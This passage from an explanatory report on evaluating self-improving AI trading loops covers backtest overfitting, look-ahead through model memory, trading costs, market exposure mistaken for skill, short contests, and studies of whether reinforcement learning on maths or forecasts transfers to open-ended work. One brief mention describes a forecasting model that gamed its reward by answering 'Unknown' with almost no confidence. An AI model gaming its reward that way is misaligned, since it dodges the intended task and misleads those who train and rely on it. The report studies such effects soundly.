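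- remain profitable at the lower bound of a bootstrap test, which draws whole weeks of results at random 2,000 times to see how much the average depends on a few good weeks.

A high score on one gate can't make up for failure on another.

In its thirteenth run on one market, the model found a trading rule that looked excellent. The rule was to sell, on some Mondays and Tuesdays, a kind of insurance against a same-day fall in QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index. The seller keeps a payment if the fund holds up and loses a larger, capped amount if it drops.

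| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Profit per trade (% of the gap between the two option strike prices) | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The rule passed eight of nine holdout gates and made a small profit overall, but the system rejected it because it lost money in one half of the period. A loop that accepted any rule with a validation Sharpe above 3 would have kept it.

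The holdout covered six months, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.4. A moderately good rule could score 0.26 over such a period, so the holdout doesn't prove that the rule was worthless. But the validation period was just as short, so its Sharpe ratio of 3.34 was never strong evidence of skill. Anyone promoting the result has to provide that evidence.

Zhang reports about two dozen campaigns, most of which found nothing. Two findings met the standards he had set in advance. One is that shares with more trading away from public exchanges tend to do worse afterwards, and the other concerns rebounds after market-wide crashes. He presents both as research findings rather than strategies. They are easier to believe because he also reports the many campaigns that failed.

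### Models that already know the test period

Neither the DSR nor a holdout detects when a strategy uses information from the future. Gencay demonstrated this by planting a strategy that used the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 in the design period and 51 in the holdout, and a DSR of 100%. Real leaks are usually subtler, but a Sharpe ratio in double figures should make a buyer check for a leak.

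Language models can also leak information through their memory of past events, which AlphaFund tries to keep out of its forecasts. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for dates after its training data ended. The 0.25 correlation could be due to chance.

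One remedy is to hide names and dates. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only prices and figures calculated from them. When it could see company names, it justified purchases with phrases like "liquor leader" and mentioned a price jump on a past date that was not in the data. In a check with the same numbers but hidden names, a model declined to trade in all 25 cases. When the researchers asked ten models to identify the disguised shares and dates, the best got both roughly right only 1.5% of the time.

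Careless timestamps can let a test trade on news before it was published. Wang tested a rule that buys after good company news and bets against the share after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he used the time of publication and traded at the next opening, it lost 0.07%. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed.

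Live testing avoids these problems. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) argues that any backtest of a trained model suffers from look-ahead, and scores systems in real time on how well they explain share price moves around earnings announcements. The best optimised systems explained close to 20% of the variation, against 8% for standard benchmarks. This is some of the better evidence that optimising against market data can produce a real gain, although explaining a price move as it happens is easier than predicting it and doesn't directly make money.

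### Costs that grow with size

Traders pay fees, and large orders also move the price against the trader. In the model that Kvasiuk and colleagues use, this price change grows with the square root of the order's size. The resulting cost is the price change multiplied by the order's size, so quadrupling the order multiplies that cost by eight. A strategy that earns a good return on $10,000 may therefore lose money on $10 million.

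A small error in the assumed trading cost can also change the result. Zhang tested selling same-day insurance on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, every morning. The trade passed the discovery and validation gates at a cost of 0.5% of the gap between the strike prices, but would have failed at 1%. He had used up one holdout before measuring the trading cost, and now requires that measurement first. Developers can make this easy to check by reporting the cost at which the profit disappears.

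### Market exposure mistaken for skill

An account that holds shares in a rising market will make money no matter who runs it. Zhu and colleagues let ten leading models trade shares in 300 large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Five of the models beat the index, which rose 36.9%. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, returned 85.3%.

The researchers then split each portfolio's return into a part common to all the shares, a part from style, and a remainder. Style means a preference for shares with some shared feature, such as recent gains or large price swings. They regressed share returns on nine such features, which left a residual for each share and day that neither the market nor style explains. Weighting these residuals by the portfolio's holdings gives its stock-picking alpha. The figures below are in percentage points and are averages over repeated runs,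 so they differ from the headline returns, which are medians.

| Model | Total | Stock-picking alpha | Style | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten models with a stock-picking alpha above zero, and its alpha was negligible at 0.2 points over more than two years. All ten gained between 11 and 29 points from style, including the one that lost money overall, so even if choosing the right style is a skill, it was not a rare one in this market. Conventional statistical models did just as well. The best returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, compared with 1.13 for Qwen.

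Wang reached a similar result in America with six small and mid-sized models, over a rally, a slow decline, and a crash and rebound. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. An alpha had to be about 14% a year to be detectable in a single run, so the average is more informative than the lack of significance in each run. The models' choices were also about as good as picking a random share from the same sector on the same day.

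The two studies show how impressive a return can look without any skill at picking shares. They don't show that a loop cannot learn that skill, because neither trained its models on returns. Zhang's loop also produced a misleading return at first. One of its candidates passed every validation gate with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but he then found that 56% of the payoff came from the market's own rise. In another search, the rules that passed discovery included both buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day gain. Since these opposite rules both worked, the profit must have come from owning the shares.

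### Edges that fade

A strategy can also be real when the loop finds it and stop working later. Gencay tested his own trading system on gold. It made 34% from 2007 to 2016 and lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold gained 257%. The market may have changed, or he may have fitted the system to the earlier decade without meaning to, and either would produce the same record.

The difference matters for carry-over because a loop that found a real pattern, rather than noise, did something right even if the pattern later faded, as the half-life model of Meng and Chen would predict. To tell the two cases apart, a developer can rerun the search with an earlier cut-off between the selection data and the test data. If the pattern was real and faded in 2025, a search that selects on data through the end of 2022 should find strategies that still work in 2023. If the profits came from selecting noise,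 they will collapse right after the cut-off wherever the developer puts it.

### How little a short contest proves

Live contests avoid look-ahead and use real prices, but they are usually very short. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) observes that researchers judge trading agents largely by profits over hours to days.

The first season of Alpha Arena ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog gives the final balances from stakes of $10,000:

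| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Claude had been above $12,000 after its large Bitcoin trade, and DeepSeek had also been well ahead before the market turned. The standings would have been different if the contest had stopped on another day. Over sixteen days, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 4.8. Even if none of the six models had any skill, the highest ratio among them should be about 6.

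The currency trial at HKU Business School was longer and larger. Ten models each began with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks. According to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Over six weeks, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio falls to about 2.9, so the best of ten unskilled traders should show a ratio of about 4.5. The school warns against treating the result as a measure of long-term ability.

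The trial is too noisy to establish its one conclusion that bears on transfer, that models which excel at reasoning or coding tests are not necessarily the best traders. The conclusion may be true, but noise would probably make the trading rankings differ from the test rankings even if trading skill and reasoning skill were identical.

A Qwen model came first in both contests and in the Chinese share test. If the rankings were random, the winner of the first contest would have had a one in a hundred chance of also winning the other two. But the three winners were different versions of Qwen, and the breakdown of the Chinese results shows no stock-picking alpha for Qwen. A shared tendency to take certain risks could explain the three wins as well as skill could.

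Repeated runs would help tell a real gain from chance. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in his 2026 test was 8.7 points.

### A checklist for accepting a financial result

Unlike an ordinary trading record, a claim of self-improvement requires comparing the improved system with the version it started from, on the same holdout data and at the same level of risk. Without this comparison, a buyer may credit the self-improvement loop with profits that the original system would have made anyway. The result should also pass every check below, because a problem revealed by any one of them could account for the whole gain.

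| Check | What to ask the developer for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A log of every trial, including abandoned runs, and a DSR of at least 95% based on it | Only the winning strategy has a record |
| Holdout | A test on unused data, after freezing the strategy, with proof that it happened once | Several versions met the same holdout |
| Length | A holdout Sharpe ratio that exceeds 2 when multiplied by the square root of the years | The record covers a few weeks |
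| Memory | Test dates after every model's training data ends, or a test with hidden names and dates | News matched to prices by day only |
| Costs | Measured costs at the intended trade size, and the cost at which profit reaches zero | Doubling the assumed cost removes the profit |
| Exposure | Alpha after market and style factors, beside the return of a simple benchmark | A rule and its opposite both make money |
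| Fading | Results by quarter, and a repeat of the search with an earlier cut-off | Profit collapses right after every cut-off |
| Repeatability | Results from several independent runs of the whole loop | The developer shows one run |

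## Controlled experiments: training on checkable answers, testing on open-ended work

Even a financial gain that passes every check shows improvement only in finance. The best evidence on whether such gains extend to open-ended work comes from mathematics, where exact scoring is easy and a small model can complete a training run in a few hours. Researchers train a model on problems with known answers, then test it on requests without them. Far fewer have trained models on forecasts or profit.

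### Why comparing two finished models is not enough

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared four well-known maths-trained models with four they had trained on chat, testing both groups on everyday requests. Across three chat benchmarks and one for creative writing, the maths-trained models' average scores ranged from 8 to 37 points, and the chat-trained models' from 42 to 54. They conclude that skills from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) do not generalise to open-ended tasks.

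The gap shows that chat training prepares a model for chat better than maths training does, but not whether maths training also helped, because it leaves out where each model started. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the raw seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that one of the four maths-trained models was built from. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge chooses between the model's answer and a reference answer, the raw model scored 4.5 and the maths-trained version scored 35.4. Their own chat training raised the same raw model to 54.0. Maths training therefore added about 31 points, compared with about 50 for chat training.

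Even in this comparison, the two models practised on different prompts, and one learned from a verifier while the other learned from a reward model. If the second writes better replies, either difference could be the reason. A trading developer needs to know which, because they can change how a model is scored without changing its task, as Sun and colleagues did when they added an AI judge to a reward based on profit.

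### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two causes. Their main experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Each run follows the same recipe, makes 15 passes over 5,000 prompts and takes about three hours on eight graphics processors.

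The prompts come from three pools: competition maths problems, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. For the first two pools, Yin and colleagues could use either a verifier or a reward model that is not given the reference answer. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model can score them. The two maths runs use the same problems in the same order and differ only in the reward.

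The benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure open-ended quality by how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval also corrects for answer length. MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
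| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths practice with a verifier improved open-ended answers a great deal, but chat practice improved them much more. On AlpacaEval the two runs are 31.3 points apart. Switching the maths run to the reward model closes only 4.4 points of that gap, and switching the prompts from maths to chat closes the other 26.9. (Nobody can make the switches in the opposite order, since a verifier cannot score chat.)

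The same switch in reward made a bigger difference on the web questions, adding 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model helps when answers to a prompt can differ in more than the final result. By that reasoning, adding an AI judge to a trading loop would do little to improve memos if the model only has to name a share and a position, but it might do more if the task also asks for a full written case.

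Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. Another team trained General-Reasoner-4B on 46 times as many web questions as the 5,000 used in the web run, and it scored slightly lower than that run on both AlpacaEval (30.3) and Arena-Hard (65.0).

### The transfer ratio

These scores are enough to calculate a transfer ratio, the gain from training elsewhere divided by the gain from direct training. A negative ratio means that training elsewhere did harm. With maths and a verifier as the source, and chat with a reward model as the direct training, the results are:

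- AlpacaEval: (29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3) = 25.6 / 56.9, or about 0.45
- Arena-Hard: (64.2 − 26.5) / (79.4 − 26.5) = 37.7 / 52.9, or about 0.71

Depending on the benchmark, the same two models therefore show either less than half of the direct gain or nearly three-quarters of it. Much of this difference comes from how win rates work. A model has to improve much more to go from winning 4% of comparisons to 14% than to go from 50% to 60%. On AlpacaEval, the gains from maths training came near the bottom of the scale, where large improvements add few points. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model was near the top, where further improvements also add few points.

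Chess ratings deal with this problem by using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. Converting the win rates to log-odds gives ratios of 0.63 on AlpacaEval and 0.68 on Arena-Hard, which nearly agree. The conversion is approximate, because AlpacaEval adjusts for length and Arena-Hard gives extra weight to clear wins. But it also gives similar ratios on the two benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model twice the size, on which Yin and colleagues repeated the main runs. That model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 14.2 to 35.6 with maths training and to 63.6 with chat training. Its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 45.6 to 69.0 with maths and to 85.1 with chat.

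| Starting model | AlpacaEval, points | Arena-Hard, points | AlpacaEval, log-odds | Arena-Hard, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The right scale depends on the question. Points are better for predicting how often a model will beat a particular rival, while log-odds are probably better for measuring how much the model improved. A developer who quotes a transfer ratio should give the three scores behind it so that a buyer can calculate the ratio on either scale.

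The ratio also depends on how well the direct training worked. With two smaller reward models, chat training reached only about 54 on AlpacaEval, which raises the ratio to 0.52 with the same maths run. More chat training lowers the ratio. AlpacaEval scores rose from 34.8 with 1,000 chat prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. Larger pools also meant more training steps, so the extra prompts may not explain the whole gain. With a bigger budget for both kinds of training, the ratio would probably still fall.

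The choice of judge also affects the size of the gap. The main scores come from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, the maths run scored 8.9 on AlpacaEval and 32.8 on Arena-Hard, while the chat run scored 21.9 and 40.5. The order stayed the same, but all the scores were much lower. Yin and colleagues did not have Gemini score the starting model, so nobody can calculate the exact ratio of the maths run's gain to the chat run's gain. On AlpacaEval it can't be above 0.41, which is the ratio if the starting model had scored zero.

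### Starting from a model that can already chat

The bottom row of the table of ratios matters most to a buyer. It covers Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant before Yin and colleagues began. Maths practice raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat practice raised the two scores to 35.1 and 45.9.

A base model can gain a lot by learning to answer a question and then stop. Before maths training, a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers on Arena-Hard ran on until they hit the length limit, but only 3% did afterwards. Almost any training on answering questions would help a model learn to stop. The Llama model could already answer and stop, so it had less to gain from training on an unrelated subject.

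Llama is also a different and smaller model, and maths training raised its MATH500 score by only 3.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the Qwen model. This smaller gain may partly explain why little transferred.

The experiments on training order avoid this problem because they use the same Qwen model throughout. In one, Yin and colleagues gave the maths practice to the version that had already finished chat training. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 79.4 to 80.2. Giving it practice on web questions instead lowered AlpacaEval only slightly, to 60.4, and Arena-Hard to 78.7.

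Training on maths first and chat second gave the best maths result of any 4B run, 83.2 on MATH500. That model also scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 for training on chat alone. Bhaskar and colleagues saw something similar when they gave chat training to the best of the four maths-trained models. Its average rose from 37.4 to 40.5, still below all four models they had trained on chat from the start.

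A developer who builds a trading loop today usually starts with a model that can already hold a conversation and write a decent memo. The ratios of 0.45 and 0.71 are too optimistic for such a model. The second-stage runs match this case more closely, and in those runs maths practice either barely changed open-ended quality or lowered it.

### From chat to mathematics

Transfer in the other direction, from chat to maths, was much stronger. The chat run used no reference answers, and only 4.4% of its prompts concerned maths or statistics, yet it scored 79.2 on MATH500 against 79.8 for the maths run, a transfer ratio of 0.93. On AIME, a harder maths test, chat training raised the score from 7.7 to 11.7 and maths training to 14.3, a ratio of 0.61. The two runs also scored almost the same on HumanEval, a programming test, at 82.3 and 82.9.

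One possible reason is that a reward model trained on human preferences has learned to favour correct reasoning. Another is that brief training of either kind mostly brings out ability that the raw model already has. The AIME results fit this second explanation fairly well, because maths training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. With one try per problem, the success rate rose from 7.7% to 14.3%. With 32 tries, the share of problems solved at least once rose only from 33.3% to 38.9%.

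If that is right, some of the apparent transfer from maths to chat has little to do with maths. A training run with a placebo reward, which carries no information about whether an answer is correct, would help measure how much of it.

### Where the gains vanish

Hu, Zhu and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Breaking Barriers* (2025). They first compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in maths, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the domains a model was trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in others. Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.08 points on maths and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge tasks.

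A few extreme cases have a large effect on these averages. Three models lost more than 23 points outside their training domains and another gained 24. The median change outside the training domain was a loss of about 2.5 points, and eight of the 18 models got worse even inside it. Some of the biggest losses may reflect badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge. One model trained on maths and code fell from 64% to 7% on TabFact, which asks whether statements about a table are true. Guessing would do far better than 7%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

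The second part of *Breaking Barriers*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, is a controlled experiment and therefore stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had training in step-by-step reasoning. They trained three copies with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

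| Test | Before | After maths | After code | After knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (facts in tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

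Maths training improved performance in programming as well as maths. The knowledge tasks showed no such gain, but no general decline either. Scores on law and table facts hardly changed, while one medical test score rose and the other fell. The clearest loss was in finance, where the score fell by 7.3 points.

FinBench scores fell after all three kinds of training, most of all after training on knowledge tasks. The cause may therefore be something the three runs had in common rather than maths itself. A transfer ratio for this benchmark would also be meaningless, because even the most closely related training lowered scores.

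Longer training on maths widened the gap between results on maths and results on other work. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.74 points on maths and fallen by 0.31 points elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had risen by 4.72 points on maths and fallen by 1.47 elsewhere. These losses are small, but a self-improvement loop is designed to keep going, and its developer may see only the rising score.

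All the knowledge tasks in *Breaking Barriers* have an answer key, like maths problems and unlike a policy memo. The experiment shows that a gain can disappear when only the subject and the style of reasoning change. For a trading loop to improve memos, its gains would have to survive that change and also the move from checkable answers to matters of judgment.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

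In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report better transfer. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems with RLVR and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
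| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at maths, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning kept its other abilities. Nobody could have detected this difference from maths scores alone. Similarly, training could have affected the other work of two trading models very differently, even if their returns were identical.

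Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with their own index, which divides the percentage improvement on other tasks by the percentage improvement on maths. The index can mislead when the maths improvement is small, or when a large gain on one benchmark hides a loss on another. For other reasoning tasks, a second imitation run, based on shorter solutions, scored 741.5 on the index, while reinforcement learning scored 79.6. The imitation run had improved little at maths and had jumped from 10.7 to 69.3 on the planning test, but it had become worse at programming. The transfer ratio avoids the small divisor because it divides by the gain from direct training on the target, and reporting each benchmark separately makes any losses visible.

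Transfer is also uneven among checkable subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained raw Qwen models on one subject at a time, using 3,000 examples per subject. Performance in maths, programming and science improved after training on other subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved little unless the models trained on those tasks directly. The pattern was much the same for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

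Cheng and colleagues suspect that models have read so much maths, code and science before this training begins that almost any practice can bring the knowledge out. They also found that restricting the maths practice to difficult problems raised scores on AIME by 5.9 points but lowered scores on HumanEval, an easy programming test, from 82.3 to 73.1.

Another approach is to make more work checkable. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare free-form answers with a reference answer, which lets them train on subjects where a simple rule would fail to grade answers correctly. They report strong results on seven benchmarks outside the training data. The method could help with the factual parts of a memo, such as how traffic changed when another city introduced a congestion charge. But it needs a reference answer, and there is none for whether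 the charge is worth having.

Tasks that take many steps gave the worst results. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated household chores, online shopping, pushing boxes through a maze or laboratory experiments. Training on chores raised the success rate at chores by 47.2 percentage points but cut the rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training on shopping itself raised the shopping rate by 23.6 points, so the transfer ratio from chores to shopping is −19.2 / 23.6, or −0.81.

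That figure exaggerates the harm to well-established abilities, because the model had only just learned to shop in a brief training run. When Liu and colleagues first gave it demonstrations that included shopping, practice at chores cut its shopping success only from 38.3% to 30.5%. Even so, training in any one environment after these demonstrations lowered success in each of the other three. Without the demonstrations, success fell in four of the six combinations that could be tested and rose by no more than 1.5 points in the other two.

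In the version without demonstrations, Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions of the household. The model trained on chores then succeeded at 23.8% of shopping tasks, up from 15.2%. The added details seem to discourage a model from relying on quirks of one environment. Market data are full of irrelevant detail, so training on trading might carry over better, though nobody has shown this for open-ended writing.

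These studies conflict less when sorted by what the model could do before the experiment.

| Starting point | Study | Training | Effect on other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model, 4B and 8B | Yin and colleagues | Maths | Large gain in chat |
| Raw model, 14B | Huan and colleagues | Maths | Gains on all eight other tests |
| Raw model, 7B and 32B | Cheng and colleagues | One subject at a time | Gains in three subjects, little in three others |
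| Trained as an assistant, 3B | Yin and colleagues | Maths | Small gain in chat |
| Trained in reasoning, 1.5B | Hu and colleagues | Maths | Gain in code, none overall on knowledge tasks |
| Trained as an assistant, 8B | Liu and colleagues | Simulated tasks | Mostly losses |

The studies also differ in their models, tests and training data, so the table can't prove that the starting point causes the pattern. In one exception, Hu and colleagues repeated their maths training on an assistant version of Llama, and accuracy outside maths rose by 1.41 points. But the second-stage runs by Yin and colleagues, which changed the starting point and kept the model and training recipe fixed, show the same pattern as the table.

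### From mathematics to markets

The largest model in the controlled experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Leading commercial models are far more capable, and a more capable model might learn more general lessons from the same training. There is little evidence of this so far. The pattern Cheng and colleagues found did not change with model size, and Yin and colleagues found a lower transfer ratio for their 8B model than for their 4B one. However, a comparison of two small models is weak evidence about much larger ones.

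The open-ended tests are also easier than the work a buyer probably has in mind. Yin and colleagues tested single replies from models that did not reason at length before answering. A policy memo requires research, drafting and revision, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Liu and colleagues tested long tasks, but each had a definite goal. None of these experiments trained a model on checkable answers and then tested it on long pieces of work that experts disagree about.

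AI judges also make the size of the gap uncertain. The reward model in the chat run and the judge in the tests both approximate human preferences, so chat training may partly teach a model to score well with AI judges. That would inflate the gain from direct training and make the transfer ratio too low. The chat run still led the maths run by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, so longer answers don't explain the whole gap. Bhaskar and colleagues found that people preferred answers from one of their chat-trained models to those from a much larger standard model, but nobody in these studies asked people to compare the maths run with the chat run.

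The biggest extrapolation is from maths to markets. Profit is a much noisier reward than an automatic check of a maths answer, so a model learns less from each trade. Maths training also rewards written reasoning that leads to the right answer, which is at least somewhat like a good argument, whereas a trade can make money without any argument. However, a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it. If JonLuca is right that a model must learn a lot about the world to predict prices, training on trading could transfer better than training on maths.

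For a trading loop that retrains a finished model, a ratio between zero and 0.2 is therefore a more sensible first guess than 0.45 or 0.71, and a loss on open-ended work is quite possible. These experiments provide no evidence that gains carry over from a loop that only rewrites prompts or trading code, because they all changed the model's weights.

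## What training on profit or forecasts does to other abilities

Forecasting real events is a closer stand-in for trading than mathematics is, because forecasters and traders both work from incomplete evidence and then wait for a noisy result. But there is much less evidence on how training on forecasts affects other abilities. One study stands out for testing a forecast-trained model on other tasks, and nobody appears to have tested a returns-trained model outside finance. Experiments with simulated customers, voters and businesses address a different risk, that a model trained to improve a commercial metric will learn bad behaviour that doesn't lower the metric.

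### How to score a forecast

Many researchers train forecasting models on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). For a forecast of an 80% chance of rain, the score is:

- if it rains, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it stays dry, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the real chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who says 100% will average 0.30 and one who says 50% will get 0.25. For questions with several possible answers, researchers add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every answer, so the worst possible score is 2.

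According to *FutureWorld* (2026), Turtel and colleagues (2025) used this score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved questions from the betting market Polymarket. The model's accuracy rose substantially. The researchers gave it information they had already collected, so it did not practice finding evidence.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, moved from yes-or-no questions to open ones, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions, and trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on them. The model gives one answer and the probability q that it is right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² plus an extra point, and a wrong one loses q². Without the extra point, the model learned to avoid penalties by answering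 "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

This training doesn't work if the questions give away their answers. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, even though the instructions forbade it. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search caught the rest. When Chandak and colleagues skipped this cleaning, training made the model worse at forecasting. They also took background articles from fixed monthly archives, because web pages change after publication. They used no articles from the last month before a question's resolution date. The test questions came from May to August 2025, after the original model was released, and from different news outlets.

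### Calibration carried over, but accuracy is another matter

On 302 test questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model many times its size. Chandak and colleagues then gave it three tests that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). Its calibration improved on all three. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

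A model can become better calibrated without knowing more. If it gets 30% of its answers right but reports 90% confidence, it can become calibrated by reporting 30% instead. Chandak and colleagues claim that calibration carries over, but not that accuracy on these tests improves. Better calibration would still help with the traffic forecast in the memo on congestion charges.

The gains probably come more from the scoring rule than from practice at forecasting. When Chandak and colleagues trained on the same questions but rewarded only right answers, the model's average Brier-type score fell below the zero it would have earned by stating no confidence in any answer. Other researchers have used an equivalent rule on ordinary short-answer questions. An external calibrator, which corrects a model's probabilities without retraining it, might work as well and be cheaper. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based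 Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing it with training on such scores at equal cost. They also note that nobody has tested whether the gains reported by Chandak and colleagues carry over to trading with real money or to tournaments against expert forecasters.

This matters for trading because profit works more like the reward for right answers than like the Brier score. Suppose a model can bet up to a fixed amount at even odds and its reward is the average return. Its best policy is to bet the full amount whenever the chance of winning is above 50%, so the reward doesn't train it to distinguish a 55% chance from a 90% chance. Sun and colleagues, for example, start from a reward of this kind, the plain ten-day return above the market index. A reward based on the logarithm of wealth would train the model to make that distinction, because the best bet is then 20% of its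 capital at a 60% chance and 80% at a 90% chance. A developer who claims that trading has taught a model to judge its own certainty should therefore state which reward was used.

### Weak transfer between kinds of forecast

Even within forecasting, a small change in the task can remove most of the gain. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of their model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and another on 20,000 open questions, then tested both on open questions. Training on open questions raised the original model's score from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. The gains were 0.095 and 0.013, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.14. The two sets of questions also came from different sources, a prediction market and *Forbes* articles, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Training on open questions alone didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts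 either.

A model that reasons badly still has an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, so training on such questions often rewards bad reasoning. Training on bets about whether a share will beat the market has the same weakness.

Chandak and colleagues also checked whether long-range forecasts were logically consistent. For instance, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%. The main text reports that training improved two measures of consistency by 44% and 19%, but the detailed results in the appendix show improvements of only 15% and 4%. On the first measure, violations fell by 75% for questions that join two events with "and" but rose by 46% for questions about an event and its opposite, so training did not make the model more logical in every respect.

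Turtel and colleagues found better transfer in a later study, *Future-as-Label* (2026). They trained a model on automatically written questions, and its gains persisted on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus questions still called for yes-or-no forecasts, though.

### Learning to search, or learning not to

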